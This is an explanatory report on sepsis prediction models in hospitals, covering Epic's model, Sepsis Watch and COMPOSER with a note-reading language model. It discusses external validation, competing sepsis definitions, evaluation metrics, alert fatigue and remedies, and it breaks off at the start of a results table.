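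There is stronger evidence that version 2 depends less on clinicians' suspicions. At Michigan, version 1 had done no better than chance on scores from before clinicians ordered any sepsis test or treatment. Researchers in the four-system study similarly cut off version 2's scores at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC fell by no more than about 0.03 at any site and was still at least 0.80 at all of them. Among the cases version 2 caught at Michigan, the median warning came 7.1 hours before the first such order.

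The check at Mass General Brigham gave a less clear result. Cutting off the scores at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic made no difference for Sepsis-3, but cutting them off at the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The lactate cut-off also raised the model's precision, which would happen if it left a smaller, sicker group of patients in whom sepsis was more common. If so, the fall in AUROC is weak evidence of leakage.

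### Moving a model to another hospital

Duke University's health system built its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, validated the model on Duke's patients, including a test on data from a different period. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, then tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 across four sites.

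They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots a model's PPV (precision) at each level of sensitivity (recall). A model that guesses at random has an area equal to the prevalence of the condition, and a perfect one has an area of 1. Sepsis Watch had areas between 0.177 and 0.252 at Summa. The retrained Epic model reached 0.24 at Mass General Brigham, where 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. So both models rank patients far better than chance, but most of their alerts are false at any useful sensitivity.

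Sepsis Watch probably managed this without retraining. Valan and colleagues call their study an external validation and say it confirms the model's "portability", which would normally mean that Duke's weights were used unchanged in Ohio, but their abstract does not state it. If the weights were unchanged, a narrow model can work in a rather different population without local data, and hospitals may not need retraining as much as Epic's design implies. If someone refitted them, the result is closer to a repetition of Epic's. Either way, the model worked in Ohio without being broadened.

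A model that does well on past records still needs much more work before a hospital can use it. Gary Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT News (*This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis*, 2025) that a new site has to rebuild the connections that feed live patient data into the model, because live sources are "totally different" from old records. Clinical leaders also have to decide who receives an alert and what that person should do. A hospital must supply this local information even if the model's weights never change.

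*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a model that transferred less well. The researchers trained a neural network on an American intensive care dataset and ran it, without refitting, on 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within six hours fell from 0.84 to 0.67. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the hours before sepsis, patients who never developed sepsis triggered 0.55 alarms an hour in Berlin, compared with 0.25 in the American data.

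The network's inputs included markers for which tests were missing, and the researchers acknowledge that these may reflect one hospital's testing habits. In Berlin, a plain logistic regression approached or beat the network at some prediction horizons, though the network had been better at all of them on the American data. The Berlin records also lacked culture results, so the researchers had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and some of the drop in performance may come from that change of label. They did not retrain the network on Berlin patients, which would have shown how much of the loss local data could recover.

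The difference from Ohio may be due as much to the patients as to the model, because everyone in intensive care is very ill and most people who visit an emergency department are not.

### Sicker patients are harder to rank

In comparisons between hospitals, Version 1 did worst where patients were sickest. The Mass General Brigham results allow comparisons between groups of patients within one health system, all scored by the same retrained model.

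For emergency patients whom triage nurses rated "less urgent", the AUROC was 0.95 by the Sepsis-3 definition. It fell to 0.88 for "urgent" patients, 0.86 for "emergent" patients and 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours of a score was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUROC differed little between the academic centres (0.88) and the community hospitals (0.90). Among people admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC over the whole stay was only 0.75.

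The headline AUROC of 0.89 is therefore much better than the figure for ward patients. About 68% of all the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of these 135,163 visits involved sepsis. Suppose a rule only ranked everyone who stayed in hospital above everyone who went home. It would catch 5,458 of the 5,832 sepsis cases and correctly clear 70% of the patients without sepsis, for an AUROC of about 0.82. Nobody could use this rule, because the decision to admit usually comes after the first scores, but it shows how much of the 0.89 can come from separating mildly ill patients from seriously ill ones. Zech's pneumonia classifier benefited in the same way from a mixture of two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

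The Mass General Brigham researchers attribute the decline to the narrower range of risk among sicker patients. The four-system study found the same pattern between hospitals. Its two tertiary centres had the lowest AUROCs, and fewer than half of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory. Sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is more complicated and harder to predict.

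Boosted trees can already combine a diagnosis with a laboratory value, so a lack of combination terms is no longer a good explanation. The cause may instead be that the structured record contains too few decisive facts, or that too few patients have each combination of illnesses for the model to learn from. Broad medical knowledge might help with the second problem, but it wouldn't help with the first without new information.

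### Three definitions of sepsis

The AUROC of 0.89 was for Sepsis-3, the definition Mass General Brigham had used to train the model. The researchers also scored the same predictions for the same 198,494 encounters against two other widely used definitions, SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event. American hospitals use SEP-1 to report their sepsis care to Medicare, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases over time.

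| | Adult Sepsis Event | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Earliest of culture, antibiotics or organ dysfunction | Culture or antibiotics | Two signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 3,881 (2.0%) | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Median warning before onset | 1.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours |

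One patient's case shows how the same alert can be judged in three different ways. A man arrives at 8:00 with a fever and a fast pulse. At 10:00 a doctor orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. At 11:00 the model's score crosses the alert threshold, and at 13:00 a blood test shows that his kidneys are failing. Two days later the culture is negative, the kidney failure is explained by another cause, and the doctor stops the antibiotics.

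Under Sepsis-3, his sepsis began at 10:00, so the alert was an hour late. Under SEP-1, it began at 13:00, when he had organ dysfunction as well as signs of inflammation, so the alert was two hours early. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, he never had sepsis because he didn't receive antibiotics for long enough, so the alert was false.

The model ranked patients best by SEP-1, a definition on which it had not trained. This is likely because SEP-1 depends heavily on abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, which are among the model's inputs, while Sepsis-3 also depends on whether a doctor suspected infection. SEP-1 cases were also sicker, with more than a fifth dying in hospital. Precision was highest for Sepsis-3 because Sepsis-3 cases were the most common. The area under the precision-recall curve was about 13 times that of random guessing for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times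 for the Adult Sepsis Event, the same order as the AUROCs.

Even studies that all use Sepsis-3 define and time sepsis somewhat differently. The four-system researchers required a two-point rise in the full organ-failure score. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues used a short bedside version of that score, and the Berlin researchers had to identify sepsis without cultures. Mass General Brigham timed sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, whereas the four-system researchers timed it from when the patient first met the criteria. A difference between these studies of a few hundredths in AUROC, or of an hour or two of warning, could therefore come entirely from how sepsis was defined and timed.

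A broader model would not settle the disagreement, because the definitions serve different purposes. Sepsis-3 was built to identify patients with suspected infection who are likely to do badly, and it includes some who turn out to have no infection. The Adult Sepsis Event is stricter so that counts stay comparable from year to year. Someone has to decide which patients the alert is for. A general model asked whether a patient has sepsis would still have to apply some definition, and if nobody specified one, it would be harder to tell which one the model had used. Retraining a narrow model on a different label at least makes the choice explicit.

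### Counting patients or counting predictions

Most published AUROCs for sepsis models are calculated from one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began or before the patient went home. But the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff respond to alerts as they arrive. Researchers can also evaluate each prediction separately by checking whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, such as eight hours.

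Suppose the model scores each of two patients every hour and alerts when a score is at least 25. A woman develops sepsis 40 hours after she arrives. Her score is at least 25 at six checks on the first day, falls, and is at least 25 again at two of the last eight checks before sepsis begins. A man stays for two days without developing sepsis, and his score is at least 25 at four checks.

Measured per patient, the model's sensitivity is 100% and its PPV is 50%, because it flagged one person with sepsis and one without. Measured per prediction with an eight-hour window, its PPV is 17%, because only two of its 12 alerts, the woman's last two, were followed by sepsis in that window. Its sensitivity is 25%, because it alerted at only two of the eight checks where it should have.

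At Tufts, the AUROC of the unretrained model was 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues evaluated it per patient and 0.62 when they evaluated it per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction, which means 6 false alerts for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second. They argue that the patient-level method is biased. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, as is common, which discards any false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the entire stay, but those stays were usually short (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

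The direction of this bias depends on which patients have longer records. In the Berlin intensive care data, patients without sepsis often did, so the bias ran the other way, as it probably had for version 1's early scores at Michigan. When the researchers matched the lengths of the records, the AUROC from each patient's highest score rose by 0.08. A figure based on highest scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long each group was observed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, list inconsistent validation methods among the reasons that few hospitals have adopted real-time sepsis models.

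The drop at Tufts is unusually large. In the four-system study, counting predictions with a 12-hour window lowered the AUROC by between 0.04 and 0.07, and at Mass General Brigham an eight-hour window lowered it by 0.05, to 0.84. Local retraining may explain some of the difference, but the method probably explains more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. Because 72% of sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, pooling all hours would raise the AUROC of a model that scored new arrivals higher than patients on their fifth day. Averaging hour by hour removes that advantage. The 0.62 is a fair measure of how well the model separates patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, which is a harder task than the one measured in the other studies.

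The time window matters just as much for the number of alerts per case. At Michigan, staff would have had to check 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, 35 to find one who did within 12 hours, and 8 to find one who did at any later point in the stay. The right figure depends on what the alert is supposed to trigger. Eight alerts per case may be acceptable if staff respond by putting the patient on a watch list, but the four-hour figure matters more if a doctor is asked to start treatment at once.

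Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce their number, but this can also block correct alerts. If the score first crosses the threshold nine hours before sepsis begins, that alert counts as false under an eight-hour window. Muting the model for eight hours then silences it until an hour before onset. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this rule, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The weights and inputs had not changed, so the drop came entirely from the muting.

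### What a broader model could still add

A more capable model would not end the dispute over definitions or remove the choice of what to count, though better ranking would improve the figures whichever definition or count is used. The more promising targets are the first hour and the patients already in hospital.

In the first hour, version 2 does not yet have a blood count, but staff often know a good deal about the patient. A triage nurse may have written that the patient is confused or has been feverish since yesterday. The Mass General Brigham researchers suggest that language models could extract such facts from notes and so improve future versions. A hospital could record some of these facts with tick boxes, such as one for new confusion like that in CURB-65, but it would have to decide in advance which facts to ask for. The hospital could also get blood counts back sooner.

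At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity at Mass General Brigham, the model flagged 15,419 of 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department. It caught 69% of the sepsis cases, but about 12,400 of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, false alerts would have to fall by roughly three quarters, to about 3,000. In the whole study population, the PPV never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

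The notes probably contain some of the information needed for that, and retraining has already used much of what is in the structured record. But the notes also contain doctors' suspicions, which leaked into version 1 through the orders doctors placed.

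## Alert fatigue

When a patient's sepsis score crosses the hospital's threshold, the record system sends a message, often a pop-up that interrupts a nurse or doctor who has just opened the chart or started an order. The clinician can accept the advice, postpone the decision or dismiss the message. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines a reminder about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians dismissed 59.6% of the 1,243 reminders and postponed another 14.6% until the patient's next visit. Most of those who dismissed the reminder said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

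A clinician who overrides an alert closes it without doing what it recommends, which may well be the right decision. Warfarin, a blood thinner, has a stronger effect when a patient also takes certain antibiotics, and many systems warn a doctor who prescribes both. If the patient needs the antibiotic today, the doctor can reasonably override the alert and order extra clotting tests. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention as irrelevant or repeated warnings accumulate. A high override rate could reflect fatigue, good judgement or both.

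Telling appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones requires reading the charts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies whose reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share was at least 63.4% for drug allergy warnings but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers read the records behind 382 medication alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so typical alerts are probably relevant more often.

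### Override rates

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8%, with single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of their 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes. The rate can be higher when a hospital counts every medication alert. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff at one institution overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they were shown in 2023.

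Figures for sepsis alerts are harder to compare, because hospitals count different responses. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner Health, a Louisiana-based system, used Epic's sepsis model at 14 hospitals. The alert asked nurses three screening questions. Over six months in 2022, nurses began 1,959 screenings and answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients. Staff started the sepsis protocol for 39 of those patients, or 16%. The paper compares this rate with the 8% to 12% of all Ochsner's alerts that led to any action. The comparison favors the sepsis alert, because the 16% covers only patients who had already passed a nurse's check. Staff started the protocol after about one in 50 of all screenings.

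Clinicians responded far more often to TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that it raised alerts on nearly 32,000 cases at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of them and confirmed 38% as sepsis, though their confirmations were not independent diagnoses. The researchers think staff adopted the system because it showed them which factors had triggered each alert. The response rate is strong evidence that staff will not ignore every sepsis alert system.

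A low response rate isn't by itself evidence of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a way to tell whether fatigue was present. They recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, a doctor who has always ignored a worthless alert is not fatigued. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* similarly said that staff there did not rely on the system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved".

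### Workload, volume and repetition

Alert fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. If clinicians have too much information to sort through, a hospital should send fewer useless alerts. If they get used to an alert, the hospital should change how that alert looks or retire old ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

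For each clinician, the researchers calculated the share of alerts accepted and related it to measures of workload, complexity and repetition. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. These are the results for reminders:

| Measure (median clinician) | Acceptance above the median | Acceptance below the median | Effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
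| Visits per year (1,357) | 21.8% | 20.6% | No clear effect |
| Reminders per visit (3.2) | 15.8% | 26.7% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats (26.2%) | 17.0% | 25.4% | 10% lower for each extra five percentage points |

Each additional reminder per visit multiplies the acceptance rate by 0.7, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three a visit would accept about 10% at five. Busy clinicians did not accept fewer reminders. Clinicians with sicker patients did, but after adjustment that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Drug alerts showed a similar pattern for repeats, though doctors and nurses accepted so few of them (under 1%) that the rate had little room to fall.

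To test whether clinicians got used to alerts, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from launch. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, who may have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six alerts is a small sample, and they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

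The study provides less evidence about irrelevance, because the researchers could not judge a million alerts one by one and used repetition as a stand-in. Repetition may also be partly a result of overrides. A reminder about an overdue test will appear again at the next visit if the doctor dismisses it, so clinicians who dismiss more reminders should also see more repeats. When clinicians overrode the first reminder, they overrode 87.9% of the later ones for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. A randomised trial of public health messages, cited by Ancker and colleagues, gives some experimental support from outside the clinic for the effect of volume. Each extra message a week cut the odds that recipients remembered the content by 41%.

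### The arithmetic of one ward

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a ward of 30 patients would have 2,880 scores a day. At Tufts Medicine, Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores reached it, and after that between 1.7% and 2.9% did. At 2%, the ward would have about 58 high scores a day. If each one sent a message, staff would receive one every 25 minutes on average. At the 4% PPV that Tufts found per prediction, two or three of the 58 would come in the eight hours before a patient developed sepsis, and those could all be for the same patient.

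Suppose high scores come in runs of eight, each lasting two hours, and no patient has two runs close together. If the hospital silences the alert for eight hours after each message, each run triggers one message instead of eight.

| Over ten days | A message for every high score | Eight hours of silence after each message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 576 | 72 |
| Messages followed by sepsis within eight hours | 23 | 3 |
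| PPV | 4% | 4% |

If a check takes ten minutes, the silence cuts the work from nearly ten hours a day to just over one. The PPV does not improve, because the rule depends only on the time since the last message, not on anything about the patient. It could even fall, since patients close to sepsis probably have longer runs of high scores, so the silence would remove a larger share of their alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that when eight hours of silence was simulated at four health systems, alerts fell substantially and the PPV stayed low.

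The alert load is lighter when counted in patients instead of messages. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* describes a different model, run on 17,441 past stays totalling about 2.4 million patient-hours. It flagged 3,532 patients, of whom 388 had sepsis, a PPV of 11%. On a ward of 30, that is about one newly flagged patient a day, one correctly flagged case every eight or nine days, and one missed case about every 20 days. Some of the false alerts may still have been useful. Within 48 hours of the first alert, 29% of flagged patients had a sepsis-related treatment, test or outcome, such as a culture, anti-infective drugs or a move to intensive care.

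### Alerts after installation

Sepsis is rarer among children in emergency departments than among adults in hospital, so false alerts are harder to avoid. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes research models with thresholds chosen to miss few cases. At those thresholds, it took 45 to 68 evaluations to find one child who would develop sepsis.

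*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) is an independent test of a commercial model in two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, a pop-up interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to call a sepsis huddle, a quick team discussion of the patient. Sepsis occurred in 0.28% of the 268,102 visits before the alert went live and 0.34% of the 331,061 visits afterwards.

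The model did worse than its vendor had reported once the evaluators accounted for the threshold in use and the timing of alerts. They say published results are hard to apply to a new site because local workflows, documentation habits and patient populations differ. Even a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would have caught 891 of the 1,114 children with sepsis in the later period while wrongly flagging about 16,500 others, or nearly 20 flagged children for each case caught.

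Treatment still became slightly faster. The average time to the first rapid dose of fluid fell by 16.7 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8), and the time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths did not change significantly. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the departments could account for some of the gain. But the result suggests that an alert with many false positives can be worth having if responding to it takes only a short conversation.

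A hospital's alert load can also change quickly. Wong and colleagues counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's model at 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients with an alert doubled, and total alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The count included at most one alert per patient per day, which is stricter than silencing alerts for eight hours, so silencing would not have prevented the rise. Alerts generally increased at large hospitals, while the change varied at small ones. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many.

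Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since a viral infection can also cause sepsis. But the researchers point out that hospitals built their sepsis workflows around bacterial infection. A nurse who already knows that a patient has COVID-19 learns little from an alert that suggests sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that even at well-resourced hospitals "there is a limit to the capacity to respond to model-driven ...".

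### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to raise the alert threshold, but this misses more cases, and at Mass General Brigham it never brought the PPV of Epic's second model above 50%. Splitting alerts into tiers avoids some of this trade-off, because only the most urgent ones need to interrupt anyone. The model in *Sepsis prediction in hospitalized children* has an "Alert" tier, which has a high PPV and prompts a bedside evaluation, and a separate "Aware" tier. Ochsner sorts patients into four risk levels and interrupts staff only for the top two.

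The best numbers on tiers come from prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often each kind of alert at a specialty hospital intercepted the prescription that triggered it:

| Tier | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

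Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and about 1% of the interceptions, so the hospital could have dropped them and kept nearly all of its interceptions. The figure for mandatory alerts is weaker evidence, because it may reflect only that prescribers had little choice. Forcing a response can do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found benefits to prescribing in almost all of them, but also describes an alert that made it very hard to order warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. The rule that kept the oncology nurse Melissa Beebe from dismissing a sepsis alert without a physician's approval carries a similar risk.

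Alerts also go to people who can't use them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital admission alert that fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, a study of Epic's sepsis alert, said they dismissed it when they were not on the patient's primary team.

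Sending the alert to one responsible person can help. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a model called COMPOSER that sent alerts to nurses, who received an average of 1.65 each a month. Nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and more than half of the responses were a promise to notify a doctor immediately. Responses stayed consistent over the five months of the study, which is the kind of evidence Ray and colleagues want. But the low volume of alerts may explain these results as well as the routing does, and the study's design cannot separate the two effects.

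Routing alerts to someone else moves the work of checking them without removing it. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a deliberately sensitive alert at the University of Michigan's children's hospital that leads to a second screen and then a bedside huddle. The second screen spares doctors most of the false alerts, but a nurse still has to do it.

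A filter, by contrast, can remove an alert by checking a fact in the chart. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear the drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, the published counts imply, 96% when the patient had not. A filter on prior use would therefore have removed nearly all the overridden alerts and kept most of the accepted ones. It is less certain that a hospital should use this filter, since a patient who took the drug safely for a week may not tolerate it for a year.

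Switching an alert off is the bluntest remedy, though it is sometimes reasonable. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. This modest drop suggests that many of the remaining alerts were not much better. The Michigan pause gave nurses relief, but nobody measured whether they then missed any cases or treated them late.

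### How much of the fatigue is missing context

Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee doctors at Penn State's main hospital about a rule-based alert that appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, 75% said that alerts came up for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, 69% that the patient was already on treatment, 67% that there were too many alerts, and 51% that they came at the wrong moment (respondents could choose several reasons). In the same group, 88% supported switching the alert off temporarily. Only 14% of the trainees invited took part, and annoyed ones were probably more likely to answer, so the order of the complaints is more informative than the percentages.

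A narrow filter can prevent alerts for patients already on treatment, because the treatment is usually recorded in the chart. Antibiotic orders were a harmful input in version 1 of Epic's model, but they are useful for filtering out alerts. Ochsner's alert skips patients who are on antibiotics, in intensive care or in hospice. When clinicians dismiss it, they can also silence it for 24 hours by reporting that the patient is already receiving adequate treatment, or for the rest of the stay by reporting that the patient is on comfort measures. The Penn State alert had no option for a patient already on treatment, and 45% of the trainees who knew of the alert did not know how to suppress it.

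These filters still let through many alerts for patients who are already being treated. Of the 237 Ochsner patients for whom nurses answered yes to every question, 182 were already receiving appropriate treatment, despite the antibiotic filter. Some may have started treatment between the alert and the screening, or had treatment that the filter did not check for. Only three were receiving end-of-life care, perhaps because the hospice filter had already removed most such patients. A stricter filter would also suppress some alerts that are needed. For example, a patient on antibiotics for a urinary infection may develop sepsis from a resistant organism, and a rule that checks only for antibiotics would silence the alert. Distinguishing that patient from one whose sepsis is already being treated appropriately takes interpretive knowledge, or at least a more detailed rule.

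Another problem is repetition. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that the typical clinician in New York received were repeats. More patient data would not fix this, because even a correct alert is not worth sending five times. The software could prevent it by using its record of which alerts it sent and how the clinician answered. At Penn State, a third of the trainees who knew the sepsis alert also heard about it from nurses, so silencing one person's pop-ups would not stop every repeat. A repeat can be useful if the patient has become worse since the last alert, so a hospital could send a second one only when the score has risen by a set amount.

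The most common complaint in the survey, alerts for patients who do not have sepsis, is the hardest to classify. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* named sepsis alerts as an example of unhelpful ones, and said that alerts often failed to use clinical information that would have suppressed them. Some of that information is in fields that a filter could check, but some is in written explanations that a person or a language model has to read, such as a doctor's note that a fever followed a transfusion. Other false alerts come from patients whose records look the same as those of patients about to develop sepsis, and no filter can remove these alerts without also removing true ones.

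## Adding a language model that reads the clinical notes

A team at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) tested how far written notes can help reduce false sepsis alerts. They started with COMPOSER, the narrow model whose alerts nurses rarely closed without responding. COMPOSER uses only structured data, so they added a large language model that reads the notes. They ran both versions on the same patients, making this the most direct test yet of whether sepsis models fail because they lack context.

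### How COMPOSER works

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network in three parts that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Its main inputs are 34 vital signs and laboratory results, their recent trends and the time since staff last measured each one.

The first part reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each value by a weight w, which depends on δ, the hours since the measurement, and on α, a number that the network learns for each kind of measurement:

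w = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × δ / 24)))

A fresh result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. COMPOSER uses the age of a result only to set this weight, so that it cannot simply learn that patients who have frequent blood tests tend to be sicker. That pattern depends on a hospital's testing habits, and the neural network that did badly in Berlin may have relied on something similar.

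The second part decides whether to make a prediction at all, with a method called conformal prediction. COMPOSER keeps two sets of examples from its training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set it calculates:

p = (stored examples at least as unusual as the new patient) / (all stored examples in the set)

Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples, and only 30 of the septic ones and 20 of the others are as unusual as the new patient. The two values of p are 0.03 and 0.02. Both are below the cut-off of 0.05, so COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. If either value were above the cut-off, the case would go on to the third part, which predicts the risk.

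Across more than 6 million hourly checks at UCSD and Emory, COMPOSER withheld about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. In Emory's emergency departments it raised 0.038 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.172 for a plain neural network with the same inputs. But its alerts were hardly more likely to be right, with a PPV of 13.4% against 13.0%.

Withholding predictions partly answers McCarthy's complaint that narrow programs cannot recognise their own limits, but the check covers only the model's inputs. If those inputs omit a patient's dialysis catheter, the check may not flag the patient as unusual. It is also unclear what staff should do with an indeterminate result, which the developers admit is hard to distinguish from a low score in practice.

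### From an uncertain score to an alert

COMPOSER-LLM, the system that Shashikumar and colleagues presented in 2025, consults a language model only when COMPOSER's score is uncertain. COMPOSER alone sent an alert at a score of 0.6. The new system works like this:

1. COMPOSER scores each emergency patient every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert whatever the notes contain, and a score below 0.5 triggers nothing.
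2. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, software cuts the patient's notes into overlapping passages. For each of about 50 signs on a fixed list, such as black stools or exposure to heat, it retrieves the five most relevant passages.
3. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model running in the health system's own secure cloud, reads the passages and answers whether the patient has the sign, with a short justification. It answers three times, and the majority answer counts.
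4. Calculators turn the signs into a likelihood for severe sepsis and for 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure, internal bleeding, alcohol withdrawal and cancer.
5. The alert fires only if severe sepsis ranks among the five likeliest conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

The calculators use Bayes' rule and treat the signs as independent of each other:

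P(condition | signs) = P(condition) × P(sign 1 | condition) × P(sign 2 | condition) × ... / P(signs)

Suppose a man has black stools, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. If these signs occur in 70%, 60% and 40% of patients with internal bleeding, their product is 0.168. If they occur in 2%, 60% and 40% of patients with sepsis, their product is 0.0048. If the two conditions are equally common, bleeding is 35 times as likely as sepsis. Sepsis might still be among the top five diagnoses, but the system would send an alert only if the notes also suggested a bacterial infection.

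The language model only answers yes-or-no questions about the text. Two physicians on the team helped draw up the list of signs, and an optimisation program set the probabilities using emergency visits from September 2023. Shashikumar and colleagues compare the design with MYCIN, though here a language model answers the questions instead of a physician.

The optimised probabilities are better understood as weights that happened to fit the records than as medical facts. Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* lists the values for a simpler version that considers only sepsis. In that version, low blood pressure has a probability of 5% in patients with sepsis, and organ dysfunction has a probability of zero, although organ dysfunction is part of the definition of sepsis.

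The language model also makes errors. For one patient, Mixtral answered that blood pressure and pulse were normal, then gave low blood pressure and a fast pulse as evidence of organ dysfunction. Asking about one sign at a time did not prevent the contradiction, but the written justifications made it easy to find.

### What the notes added

The main test used emergency visits from October to December 2023. The team then ran the system silently on new patients for six weeks in May and June 2024.

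| System | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per patient-hour | PPV in the silent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
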